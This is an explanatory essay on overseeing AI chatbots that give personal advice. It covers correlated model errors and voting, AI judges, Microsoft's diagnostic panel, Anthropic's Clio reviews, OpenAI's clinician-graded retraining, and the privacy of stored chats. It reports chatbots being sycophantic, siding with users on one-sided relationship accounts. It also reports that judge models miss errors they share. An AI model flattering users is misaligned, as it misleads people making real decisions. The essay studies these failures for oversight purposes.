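If the errors are independent, the chance that two particular models are wrong and the third is right is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009. There are three such pairs, so the chance that exactly two models are wrong is 0.027. The chance that all three are wrong is 0.1³ = 0.001. The majority is therefore wrong in 2.8% of cases, so voting removes almost three-quarters of a single model's errors.

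Now suppose 6% of cases mislead all three models. Each model is still wrong in 10% of all cases, so its other errors make up 4% of all cases and fall among the remaining 94%. Its error rate there is 0.04 ÷ 0.94, or about 4.26%. If those errors are independent, the majority is wrong in 3 × 0.0426² × 0.9574 + 0.0426³ ≈ 0.53% of the remaining cases. The majority's total error rate is therefore 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.0053 ≈ 6.5%.

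If the three models make all the same errors, they always give the same answer, and the majority is wrong in 10% of cases, as often as one model alone.

Adding more models helps only with the errors they don't share:

| How the errors are related | Three models | Fifteen models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | 2.8% | 0.003% |
| 6% of cases mislead every model, the rest independent | 6.5% | 6.0% |
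| All coincide | 10% | 10% |

Real errors can be partly shared, and *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) treats the overlap as a matter of degree. It shows that as the number of models grows without limit, the vote's error rate approaches Φ(Φ⁻¹(*e*) ÷ √ρ), where *e* is each model's own error rate, ρ is the correlation between the models' underlying tendencies to err, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If *e* is 10% and ρ is 0.5, the vote would be wrong in 3.5% of cases even with an unlimited number of models. As ρ approaches 1, that error rate rises to 10%.

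### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, one with 71 models and the other with 349. When two models on the smaller leaderboard both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. On the larger leaderboard, they did so 42% of the time, against 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

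A second AI model may give the same answer as the first, even if it comes from a different company. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

Mistakes in the answer key could explain some of the overlap among the best models. If the key is wrong, every model that gives the right answer is marked as making the same error. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. According to Kim and colleagues, that study used a measure that adjusts for accuracy and accounts for the probability a model gives each option.

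Results from 2026 suggest that models still tend to make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer 98.4% of the time, but voting doesn't reveal which one is right. Weaker models in the group may account for part of the vote's shortfall, but finding the best model requires grading them all first.

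In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found that 67 models from 21 providers all failed on the same 17 of 330 competition maths problems (5.2%). Voting, repeated sampling and debate cannot solve those problems if they end by choosing one of the models' answers. A debate could do better only if it produced an answer that none of the models had started with. Based on how often pairs of models failed together, Chen would have expected all of them to fail on only 2.3% of the problems, so a developer who compares models two at a time will underestimate the risk that they all fail together.

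With only seventeen failures, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%. Maths questions may also make the models look better than they are. When the models had to answer graduate-level science questions in their own words, as a companion always does, instead of picking from a list, they all failed on 12.7%. However, Chen used AI judges to grade those answers.

Buying the second model from another company helps a little. In a mixed set of questions, Chen found an average correlation of 0.53 between the errors of models from the same family and 0.46 between those of models from different families. *Hidden Clones* (2026) tested 17 models that answer questions about pictures, five of them from one family. On some questions, related models outvoted the best model when it was right. Overall, voting beat the best model by only 0.41 percentage points.

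Developers can reduce shared errors by choosing models that differ. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), groups of models chosen for diversity gave fewer wrong majority answers than equally capable groups on all ten benchmarks. The reduction was only 0.2 per 100 questions on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions. It was 4.3 per 100 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. On that exam, the diverse groups also failed to reach a majority on 5.5 more questions per 100.

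Those disagreements might be useful in a health tool, which could pass the cases to a person. Suppose a company runs two models with the error rates from the earlier example, including the 6% of cases that mislead every model. The models would disagree in about 7.7% of cases. If a clinician read all of those and always got them right, errors would fall from 10% to 6.2%. The clinician would never see the remaining errors, because both models would agree on the wrong answer.

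### When one model judges another

A model that checks another model's answers can't catch a mistake it would make itself. Kim and colleagues took the most accurate model from each company on the smaller leaderboard and used its answers to mark the other models. Each judge overrated less accurate models, especially those from its own company, because it marked their wrong answers as right whenever it had made the same error. It also underrated more accurate models, because it marked their right answers as wrong when its own were mistaken.

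Companies sometimes use a cheaper model as the judge because it has to read so much. That is reasonable if the judge only has to check whether a reply mentions a crisis line. It is riskier if the judge has to decide whether a reply subtly encouraged someone to leave her husband, since a weaker model may miss the encouragement or mark down a reply that is better than it could have written.

### Advice without an answer key

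Nearly all of these figures come from questions with a known answer, but there is no known answer to whether the woman should leave. The only subjective task in Kim and colleagues' study was rating how well résumés suited particular jobs. Twenty models' ratings tended to differ from the researchers' in the same direction, with a correlation of about 0.65 between typical models from different companies. The researchers' ratings may have caused some of that, because if the researchers rated an applicant too harshly, every model would have seemed too generous to that person.

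Kim and colleagues also cite Wenger and Kenett, who found that AI models' responses to creative tasks resemble one another much more than people's do. Creative work and résumé screening differ from counselling, but both findings make it likely that four other chatbots would give the woman much the same advice as her companion. She could easily treat their agreement as if four people had independently reached the same view.

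Sycophancy makes the models' agreement even less informative, because they will tend to side with her whether or not she is right. Each model also has only her account of the marriage, so asking a fifth would add no new facts about her husband.

Changing what the second model sees may therefore help more than changing the model. A developer could show it the couple's quarrel without revealing who was asking, which worked for Christian and Mazor. It would then be less likely to flatter her, but it would still be reading her account of the quarrel.

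### Microsoft's panel of AI doctors

A single model playing every member of a panel has done well in diagnosis. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) reports that a study published in *Science* in October found Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. The system starts with a few sentences about a patient and must ask for any other information.

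In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), one language model plays a panel of five doctors. Dr. Hypothesis ranks the three likeliest diagnoses and updates the list after each finding. Dr. Test-Chooser selects up to three tests that would best distinguish between them. Dr. Challenger looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis and suggests tests that could prove it wrong, while Dr. Stewardship objects to expensive tests that would add little. Dr. Checklist makes sure that the test names are valid and the reasoning is consistent. After discussing the case, the panel asks the patient questions, orders tests or commits to a diagnosis.

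In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's model o3, working without the panel, fixed on a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other tests at an estimated total cost of $3,431, and got the diagnosis wrong. The panel considered poisons available in a hospital and asked the patient about hand sanitiser. The patient admitted drinking it, a blood test supported this, and the cost was $795.

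This is one of the cases that the researchers picked out to explain the difference. The overall results for the *Science* study, which used GPT-5, come from Antipov (2026), in *Врачи с позором проиграли GPT-5 в постановке диагнозов*, a Russian news report:

| Who diagnosed the 304 hard cases | Correct |
| --- | --- |
| Physicians without reference material | 22.3% |
| Physicians with reference material | 36.1% |
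| GPT-5 alone | 78.9% |
| GPT-5 with the panel | 83.2% |

The panel therefore accounts for 4.3 percentage points, or about 9%, of the 47.1-point gap between MAI-DxO and the physicians with reference material, and the underlying model accounts for the rest. Those 4.3 points amount to roughly 13 more correct diagnoses out of 304.

The panel did more to control spending. DoNews' *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese article on the study, reports that the average estimated cost of a diagnosis fell from $8,409 with GPT-5 alone to $5,430 with the panel. The physicians with reference material spent less than the panel, at $4,725, but a version of MAI-DxO with a strict budget cost $2,241 per diagnosis and was still right in 80.9% of cases.

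Weaker models gained more from the panel. In the 2025 tests, the panel raised accuracy by an average of 11 points across models from several companies. For o3, already one of the strongest, accuracy rose only from 78.6% to 81.9%, which could have been chance. Running several panels separately and having another panel choose among their diagnoses raised it to 85.5%. Some of that gain may have come from extra information rather than from asking the same model again, because the separate panels ordered more tests between them, at $7,184 a case instead of $4,735.

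Five roles can help even if they all have the same knowledge, because a role can make a model use information from its training that it would otherwise overlook, though it can't supply a fact that the training lacked. Nori and colleagues found that o3 alone often seemed to stick with its first impression, whereas the panel looked for evidence against its own. The panel also gets findings from outside itself, such as a blood test, which can contradict all five doctors at once. The woman's companion could play a challenger too, but it can't order a test to find out whether her husband cared.

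The comparison with physicians is limited because they were generalists working alone, whereas in practice specialists or a team would often handle such cases. Comparing a panel with a team of specialists would be fairer, but nobody has done that yet. Every patient in the hard set had a disease, so the test couldn't show how often MAI-DxO would diagnose disease in a healthy person. The *Science* paper's 15 authors all work for Microsoft, which plans to test the system with real patients in Boston.

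### A second model or a colleague

A second model is much faster and cheaper than a human consultant. Physicians in the 2025 study took an average of 11.8 minutes per case, and running o3 cost about 15 cents. A therapist who calls a colleague takes up 20 minutes of that colleague's day and may have to wait until Monday.

The second model can also read the whole conversation, which helps with questions that the text can answer. If the woman tells her companion that her marriage was over years ago, a second model could search three weeks of messages and find that the companion said so first. Even a model with the same values and training as the companion could do this if it had access to the messages.

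A colleague is better placed than a second AI model to judge whether the companion influenced the user too much. The colleague learned her work from teachers and clients, and has probably seen some people regret leaving and others regret staying. The therapist who consults her also knows her well enough to guess where she will disagree with him, whereas a user has little way of knowing how much two chatbots' training overlaps.

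The colleague can also hold the therapist to account. He can reject her advice, but he will have to explain why if she asks next month what happened. A user can close the second chatbot without explaining why, or keep asking until it approves, which is easier than ringing five colleagues. But a second model that can block replies inside a product has more power than any colleague.

The colleague also answers to her profession for her own conduct, and could face a complaint if she told the therapist to lie to his client. No profession can discipline a second model, so the company that installed it has to answer for the first model's errors and for the second's failure to catch them.

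## Reviewing many AI conversations and taking expert advice

A second model that judges a chatbot's replies one at a time can approve every reply and still miss a pattern, such as siding with the user too often. Finding such a pattern requires aggregate review, which means studying many conversations together. The company can then retrain the chatbot. It can also ask outside experts which replies are good and which products it should build.

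### How Clio summarises conversations

The worst problems are too rare for staff to find by reading a random sample of conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that it might distort users' beliefs, values or actions. Anthropic estimates that about one conversation in 6,000 has severe potential to distort a user's actions, for example by leading them to send a relative a message they later regret. The researchers had a model label the conversations to find the 250 or so such cases in the sample.

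Anthropic's tool for such studies, Clio, lets staff see patterns without reading the conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. A model answers a question about each conversation, such as what the user wanted, and leaves out private details.
2. Software groups similar answers into clusters and drops any cluster with too few conversations or accounts.
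3. A model writes a title and summary for each cluster, again without private details.
4. Another model reads the summaries and removes any cluster that still contains private information.
5. The software sorts the remaining clusters into broader categories that staff can browse.

Clio sorted 19,476 invented chats into the right categories with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. Clio also helped Anthropic find mistakes in its safety filters, which had flagged combat statistics from Dungeons & Dragons as harmful and often missed translations of sexually explicit text.

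Identifying a conversation's topic is easier than judging whether a reply went too far. In 2026 Anthropic let researchers from Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluation group METR use Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, for their own studies. Anthropic found that a poorly worded question could put conversations into misleading categories, and that such errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the underlying conversations. The tool also can't find a single extreme case, because it drops small clusters to protect privacy. When Anthropic investigates abuse, it switches off that protection, and authorised staff can trace results to accounts.

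### Making Claude less agreeable about relationships

One of Anthropic's own studies with the tool, *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), covers almost exactly the divorce case. Researchers sampled a million conversations from March and April and kept about 639,000 from different users. In about 38,000 of these, people wanted advice on what to do in their own lives. An automated grader found sycophancy in 9% of the advice conversations but in 25% of those about relationships, which would be roughly 1,100 conversations. Claude often agreed that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's side.

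Users also argued with Claude more often about relationships than about other subjects, and Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where they argued, compared with 9% where they didn't. The researchers invented scenarios based on the ways people argued, such as a user supplying a lot of one-sided detail. During training, Claude wrote two replies to each scenario, and a second copy of Claude graded them against the company's constitution.

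To test this, the researchers had the new model continue real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic. In conversations about relationships, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6. The test was difficult because the new model had to depart from flattery presented as its own earlier replies. But the comparison may have favored Opus 4.7 if some of the conversations were ones in which Opus 4.6 had been sycophantic. Anthropic says it can't tell how much of the improvement came from the new training data. Claude models also did the grading, and they may have missed flattery that they would have written.

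### OpenAI's review with 170 clinicians

OpenAI gave human experts a larger part in its review. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how the company defined several kinds of harm, measured them, checked its definitions with outside experts, retrained the model and measured again. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners helped by writing ideal replies, analysing and rating the models' replies, and advising on the general approach.

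Psychiatrists and psychologists graded just over 1,800 replies to difficult conversations, comparing the new version of GPT-5 with the older GPT-4o. OpenAI also compared the new version with the 15 August version of GPT-5, using automated tests and estimates of how ChatGPT's behaviour had changed in actual use.

| Subject | Fall in undesired replies, judged by clinicians | Replies that passed automated tests | Estimated fall in undesired replies in actual use |
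| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 39% (677 replies) | 27% before, 92% after | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 52% (630 replies) | 77% before, 91% after | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 42% (507 replies) | 50% before, 97% after | About 80% |

The automated tests show the largest change but are the weakest evidence. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company built the tests for mental health and emotional reliance around cases its existing models handled badly. The August version was therefore bound to score low, and almost any different model would probably have done somewhat better, though this can't explain all of the rise from 27% to 92%. Models also graded the replies, using the same policies that OpenAI was training ChatGPT to follow.

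The clinicians' grades deserve more weight, although OpenAI chose the clinicians and published the results. By their count, the rate of undesired replies to these difficult conversations was still 48% to 61% of the rate with GPT-4o.

The clinicians agreed with one another on 71–77% of replies. If each had rejected half the replies at random, they would have agreed 50% of the time, so this is better than chance but far from unanimous. When two supervisors disagree about how firmly to challenge a client, their therapists will work differently, but a company has to turn the disagreement into one standard for hundreds of millions of people. A score of 97% therefore means that ChatGPT nearly always met OpenAI's standard, not that 97% of clinicians would approve of its replies.

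In November 2025, OpenAI reported that its next model, GPT-5.1 Instant, did slightly worse on mental health tests than the October version, though still better than the August one. Because a new model can lose some of the previous one's improvement, the company has to repeat the tests each time.

OpenAI has since changed its methods too. Its *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announced tests that simulate long conversations, and its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) includes tests in which simulated users try to provoke bad replies. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI also had it rewrite the last reply in real conversations, after removing details that identified the user. The AI commentator Zvi, in *GPT 5.5*, saw no improvement in the model's scores on mental health, emotional reliance or self-harm. He also objected that the scores measure only whether a reply broke OpenAI's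 policy, and a reply that follows the policy can still be poor advice.

### Who advises the companies

The clinicians came from OpenAI's Global Physician Network, which had nearly 300 members in October 2025. By May 2026, OpenAI was describing it as more than 260 licensed physicians in 60 countries. OpenAI also has a much smaller council that advises on policy and products. Becker's Behavioral Health's *OpenAI forms AI, well-being council* reported that the council launched with eight members. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) now lists six and no longer includes anyone from Stanford or Oxford.

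The outside researchers who used Anthropic's tool were not advisers, but they make a useful comparison because they could publish what they found.

| | OpenAI's expert council | OpenAI's physician network | Outside researchers at Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who chooses them | OpenAI | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| What they see | The company's plans, at meetings with its staff | Models' replies to test cases, and draft policies | Categories and percentages from about 250,000 conversations per group |
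| Is their view published? | OpenAI describes some of the advice | OpenAI publishes combined results | Yes, and they may publish findings that embarrass Anthropic |
| Can they stop a release? | No, they advise and OpenAI decides | OpenAI describes no such power | No |

An outside chair, such as the one Woebot's safety committee had, can put an awkward subject on the agenda. In describing its council, OpenAI doesn't say who sets the agenda.

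OpenAI says it has taken some of the council's advice. Members helped decide which parental controls to build first and how to word the message to parents whose teenager seems to be in distress. The council and the physicians also helped shape Trusted Contact, which alerts a person the user has chosen.

### The council's advice against an adult mode

The council had less influence over whether OpenAI built a product at all. In October 2025, hours after OpenAI introduced the council, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, the announcement surprised OpenAI's staff.

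*The Wall Street Journal* later reported that all eight council members had warned against the plan. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* says they thought users could become unhealthily dependent on ChatGPT and children would almost certainly find a way in. OpenAI kept working on the feature. At one point its age check was mistaking about 12% of minors for adults. The Decoder puts the number of under-age users at about 100 million a week, so that error rate could have let in about 12 million of them.

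OpenAI postponed the feature in early March 2026 and shelved it indefinitely later that month. heise online's *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode* reports that criticism from investors and resistance inside the company were decisive. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) partly credits the advisers. The council may have strengthened the objections of people with more power, but its unanimous opposition did not stop the work when it gave the warning.

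Doctors can usually reject a hospital ethics committee's advice too, but their colleagues can normally read the advice in the patient's record and ask why it wasn't followed. The public learned of the council's warning from a newspaper. OpenAI could let the council publish its advice on major products alongside the company's reply. Members might then be more guarded, but OpenAI would have to explain why when it overruled them.

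### The case for following a relationship over months

Williams and colleagues think neither expert councils nor current monitoring gives companies all the oversight they need, because some harms develop over weeks or months. A user may come to depend on a chatbot, see less of other people, avoid what she fears or grow surer of a distorted belief. Each conversation may look safe on its own, so a monitor that checks conversations separately can miss the change. Clinical supervisors follow a client's progress over time, and Williams and colleagues want oversight of AI to work "at the timescale of relationships" too, with a clear way to escalate concerns and report even subtle harm.

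They also argue that present monitoring concentrates on suicide and self-harm, partly because these are the most visible harms and expose companies to lawsuits. OpenAI's newest safeguard, introduced in May 2026, fits this pattern. Its "safety summaries" are short notes that ChatGPT can carry from one conversation to another for a limited time. They could help it connect a worrying remark on Monday with an innocent-looking request on Thursday, but they cover only suicide, self-harm and harm to others. They would not record that the companion had supplied the woman's opinion of her husband.

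The criticism is less fair when applied to aggregate review, because OpenAI now tests for emotional reliance and Anthropic has studied distorted beliefs and values. But Anthropic's study used snapshots of conversations, and the company admits that its safeguards work mainly on individual exchanges.

Oversight is the last of three levels in the proposal. First, a company should state the values it wants in specific clinical terms, because "be helpful" doesn't specify when reassurance would feed somebody's anxiety. Second, it should train the model on those values and check that the training worked. Williams and colleagues use the term "alignment plausibility" for a structured case, supported by evidence, that a system's values, training and oversight are consistent with safe and good outcomes. Regulators could ask for this case much as they ask medical device makers to explain why a device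 should work.

Australia's medicines regulator has said that a general chatbot used for a medical purpose may count as a medical device. Its maker must then either prevent that use or show that it is safe. To show safety, the maker could submit its case for alignment plausibility.

### Objections to the proposal

Tracking how a companion affects a user over time requires a great deal of surveillance. To notice that the companion had shaped the woman's opinion, a monitor would need months of her messages, including what she wrote about her husband, who never agreed to the monitoring. A therapist's supervisor usually hears about a client without learning her name, but a company would have to link the messages to an account.

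A monitor that detects dependence would produce a list of the most dependent users. A clinician could use the list to help those users, but an advertiser would want it too. Tech Brew (2026) reports that Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned over advertisements in ChatGPT. She warned that users had given OpenAI an "archive of human candor" and that the company would have strong incentives to override its own rules.

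Tools like Clio can't easily solve this. According to Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, the ordinary version never analyses a specific person's behaviour, but Williams and colleagues need that kind of analysis. Even summaries covering many people carry some risk. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) found that a tool of this kind can leak one person's health details, though they tested a local copy on invented patients.

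A less intrusive design would report to the user instead of the company. A second model could search the woman's stored conversations for the origin of an opinion and send the result only to her, so no employee would need to see it. She might disregard the message, but she would at least know where the opinion came from.

The comparison with supervision is also limited by the poor evidence that supervision helps clients. A company could copy every feature of supervision and still not know whether users were better off. Williams and colleagues ask for evidence before and after release, but mainly evidence that the system conforms to its stated values. A chatbot could gently challenge every distorted belief, as its designers intended, without making users any better off.

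They would also let developers choose how to measure success, although regulators could set minimum expectations. OpenAI's results show how much that choice matters, since the same update looked much better in the company's automated tests than in the clinicians' grades. Williams and colleagues concede that the science of measuring alignment is immature but argue that a demanding standard would push companies to develop it. That is reasonable if regulators choose at least some of the tests, because otherwise companies will probably develop the measures on which they do well.

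### What changes for the woman in the divorce case

Retraining changes a chatbot for everybody who uses it, so a mistake spreads as widely as an improvement. If the experts make a chatbot too quick to recommend professional help, it will send people to therapists they can't afford, and those people won't be able to turn to another copy of it with different habits.

The correction also comes too late for the conversations that revealed the problem. Seven weeks passed between the two GPT-5 versions that OpenAI compared. If the woman wrote to her companion every evening, she would have had 49 conversations in that time. A therapist with fortnightly supervision would have discussed her case three or four times, and his supervisor could also ask him what she did next. Anthropic can't learn from transcripts whether Claude changed anybody's mind, so it proposes interviewing users afterwards.

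The therapist took the case to supervision because his own sentence bothered him. Claude doesn't bring cases to Anthropic's researchers, who decide what to look for. If they never ask whether users repeat Claude's opinions as their own, the summaries are unlikely to show it.

Users can send in a conversation by pressing the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. In Anthropic's study, they gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations that might distort their judgment, but less often than usual when they seemed to have acted on distorted values or sent messages that weren't really their own. The woman might already have told her husband that the marriage was over before she pressed thumbs-down.

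## Keeping confidences when someone else reads the case

The woman in the divorce case has told her therapist things about her marriage that she has told nobody else, and his supervisor now knows some of them. If she confides in a chatbot instead, strangers may read what she writes. Having someone else see what she said might help her, but she might also say less if she knew it would happen.

### How a therapist brings a client to supervision

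The therapist should tell clients about supervision before they tell him anything, because a client who learns of it later can object but can't take back what she has already said. In the first session, he can explain that he discusses his work with a supervisor, that he leaves out names, and that the supervisor has to keep what she hears confidential. The ACA code requires supervised counselors to explain how supervision limits confidentiality and who will have access to the records.

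The law can be less demanding. HIPAA, the main American law on health privacy, lets clinicians consult one another about a patient's treatment without the patient's written permission. A therapist may therefore lawfully call a colleague about a client without having told the client, who might feel betrayed if she found out.

In supervision, as in consultation, the practitioner leaves out identifying details. Removing the name isn't always enough, because in a small town "a vet whose husband coaches the girls' football team" could be only one person. He can leave the job vague, but he shouldn't invent a different one, since the supervisor may draw conclusions from it. If the supervisor recognises the couple anyway, she should tell him at once, and he should take the case to somebody else.

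The supervisor owes the client the same confidentiality as the therapist does. If she meets the husband at a party, she has to behave as if she had never heard of him.

Notes and recordings need more care because they outlast the conversation. The ACA requires the client's permission before a supervisor hears a recording or reads a transcript. Changing the client's name does not disguise her voice, so she should know who will listen, where the therapist keeps the file and when he will destroy it. His supervision notes can refer to her by a number, as long as he stores the list matching numbers to names somewhere else.

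### When confidentiality gives way

The best-known exception to confidentiality comes from a killing in California that a therapist had tried to prevent. In August 1969, Prosenjit Poddar told a psychologist at the University of California's hospital in Berkeley he was going to kill a young woman. He didn't name Tatiana Tarasoff, but the psychologist could easily have worked out whom he meant. After consulting two psychiatrists, the psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar. They did, but released him when he seemed rational and promised to stay away from her. The head of psychiatry then asked the police to return the psychologist's letter and ordered staff to take no further action. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her in October.

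Her parents sued. In 1974 the California Supreme Court held that therapists had a duty to warn. It reheard the case and in 1976 replaced this with a broader duty of reasonable care. "The protective privilege ends where the public peril begins," the majority wrote. A therapist might meet the broader duty by warning the victim, calling the police or taking some other step. British Columbia now invokes this duty against OpenAI.

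American states have since adopted different rules. California's legislature limited the duty to cases where a patient has told the therapist of a serious threat of violence against a reasonably identifiable victim. A therapist there can meet the duty by making reasonable efforts to tell both the victim and the police. In 1999 the Supreme Court of Texas declined to create such a duty. Texas law allows a therapist to tell the police or medical staff about a threat but doesn't require it, so a therapist who moves from California to Texas should look up the rules before a patient makes a threat.

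This exception clearly does not apply to the divorce case. The client has not threatened anyone, and her husband has no right to know what she says about him.

### What happens to a private chat

Suppose she tells ChatGPT that her husband probably never loved her. On a personal plan, OpenAI can use the conversation to train its models unless she turns off a setting called "Improve the model for everyone", as Carter (2026) explains in *Is ChatGPT Safe?*. OpenAI doesn't train on conversations from business accounts by default. The AI Downside's *ChatGPT Trains on Your Chats by Default* (2026) notes that opting out doesn't reach data OpenAI has already used. It also describes forum posts by users who found the setting switched back on, although OpenAI says it respects opt-outs.

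People may read the conversation too. According to OpenAI's help page on consumer data, authorised staff may look at chats to provide support a user has asked for, to handle legal matters and, unless the user has opted out, to improve the company's models. Staff must have a need to know and complete privacy training first, and the company logs every access. Reviewers can also look at chats flagged by OpenAI's software, for instance before the company sends a friend the limited Trusted Contact message.

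Some of the readers work for other companies. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, September 2026) describes press reports that outside workers review chats in an operation called Project Lily. *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* (Ferreira, 2026) gives the aim as improving ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI anonymises the chats but acknowledges that some sensitive information may remain visible, according to *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (Tech Times UK, 2026). Removing the woman's account name wouldn't hide who she was if she had typed her husband's name and their village. Constantin adds that Europe's top court ruled in 2025 that the company collecting the data must tell users. In Europe that would be OpenAI's job, whoever employs the contractors.

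If she deletes the chat, OpenAI removes it within 30 days, with exceptions for legal and safety reasons. Deleting it doesn't undo any training that has already happened.

Other developers keep chats for different periods. Under Anthropic's August 2025 consumer terms, users choose whether the company may train on their chats. If they agree, it keeps data for up to five years. Otherwise, it generally removes deleted chats within 30 days. It can keep chats for up to two years if its software flags them as breaking the rules. Google warned in its 2025 notice for the Gemini chatbot that it could keep chats that human reviewers had read for up to three years, separately from the user's account, even if she deleted her history.

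| | Supervision | Consumer chat service |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consent | The therapist explains supervision at the start, and the client can ask about it | The user accepts a privacy policy and has to find the settings |
| Identifiability | The supervisor usually hears a summary without names | A reviewer may see the user's exact words, including any names she typed |
| The reader's duties | A professional duty to the client | Duties to an employer, under a contract the user hasn't seen |
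| Purpose | To help this client and improve the therapist's work | Safety, support, legal matters or a better product |
| Remedy | The client can complain to a professional body or sue | The user can complain to the company or a regulator, or sue, but may never learn who read the chat |

Chat services do better in one respect, because a contractor hundreds of miles away is unlikely to meet the husband at a party, whereas the supervisor may well live in the same town. But a contractor who grades replies for quality has no role in helping the woman. If he notices that the chatbot is repeating her husband's faults back to her, he can mark the reply down, but she will never hear about it.

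### Whether a court can read it

In *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), the US Supreme Court held that federal courts must protect what a client tells a licensed psychotherapist in confidence. States have their own versions of this protection, called privilege, and a client may lose the privilege by making her mental health an issue in the case. California's privilege covers information that a therapist shares with people whose help is reasonably necessary for the therapy, who should normally include a supervisor.

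Conversations with chatbots have no such privilege, and one judge's reasoning suggests that they won't get it soon. Bradley Heppner, a businessman charged with fraud, had used Claude to write reports on his possible defence, and FBI agents seized about 31 documents recording these exchanges. In *United States v. Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) ruled that prosecutors could read them. Attorney-client privilege didn't apply because Claude isn't a lawyer, and because Anthropic's policy at the time allowed the company to train on chats and disclose them to third parties. Rakoff also found that Heppner hadn't used Claude to get legal advice, which it says it can't give, though he thought this was a closer question.

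The judge also quoted an article arguing that every recognised privilege depends on "a trusting human relationship", such as one with a licensed professional who is subject to discipline. A court that accepted this argument would reject a therapy privilege for chatbots too.

Other courts have protected some chats under a different rule, the work-product doctrine, which covers material prepared for a lawsuit. *When Your Litigation Team Uses ChatGPT* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) describes four civil rulings from Michigan, Colorado, Texas and New York, issued between February and June 2026. All four held that using an AI tool doesn't in itself give up the protection. The Michigan judge wrote that AI programs "are tools, not persons", according to Paul, Weiss' *Federal Courts Reach Different Outcomes*. The New York judge blocked a demand for a man's entire ChatGPT account and thought it reasonable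 to expect some privacy. Lee and colleagues call Heppner an outlier and argue that the rulings differ mainly because the facts of the cases were different.

None of this helps the woman much. If she asks ChatGPT to help her prepare for a custody hearing, a court might protect those messages. But her three weeks of messages about whether her husband ever cared weren't preparation for a hearing, so his lawyer could ask for them. Racovsky (2026), in *ChatGPT como testigo*, cites a *Washington Post* count of at least 12 American cases in two years that involved chatbot histories. That is very few for a product with hundreds of millions of users, though the count probably misses many cases.

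A court can also stop a company from deleting chats. In May 2025, in the copyright case that *The New York Times* and others brought against OpenAI, a magistrate judge ordered the company to keep ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted themselves. The obligation to keep new chats ended that September, but the court later ordered OpenAI to give the other side 20 million chats with identifying details removed. Rakoff quotes a judge's finding, made in the same litigation in January 2026, that users have no substantial privacy interest in conversations they "voluntarily disclosed" to the platform. A therapist may also have to keep records for a lawsuit, but normally only those of people involved in it, whereas almost none of the users whose chats OpenAI had to keep had anything to do with the *Times*.

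Chats can also become public. In December 2026 a federal judge ordered the release of the Tumbler Ridge attacker's ChatGPT conversations, which OpenAI and its chief executive had fought to keep secret (Owen, 2026, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*). The public interest in this case is strong, because outsiders need the messages to judge whether OpenAI should have called the police.

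### The sale of Character.AI's chats

Users of Character.AI, a companion service, wrote to its characters for company, romance or advice. When the company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, the stored chats were among its most valuable assets. They came from more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million belonging to minors, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026).

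Thirty-nine states, Washington, D.C., and the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcies asked for an ombudsman to advise the court on users' privacy in Character.AI's bankruptcy sale. The company replied that its privacy policy already allowed the transfer of user data. *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026) reports that the judge encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman but didn't require one. The states also set nine conditions for protecting user data, but Rijo found none of them in the draft contract (*Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, 2026).

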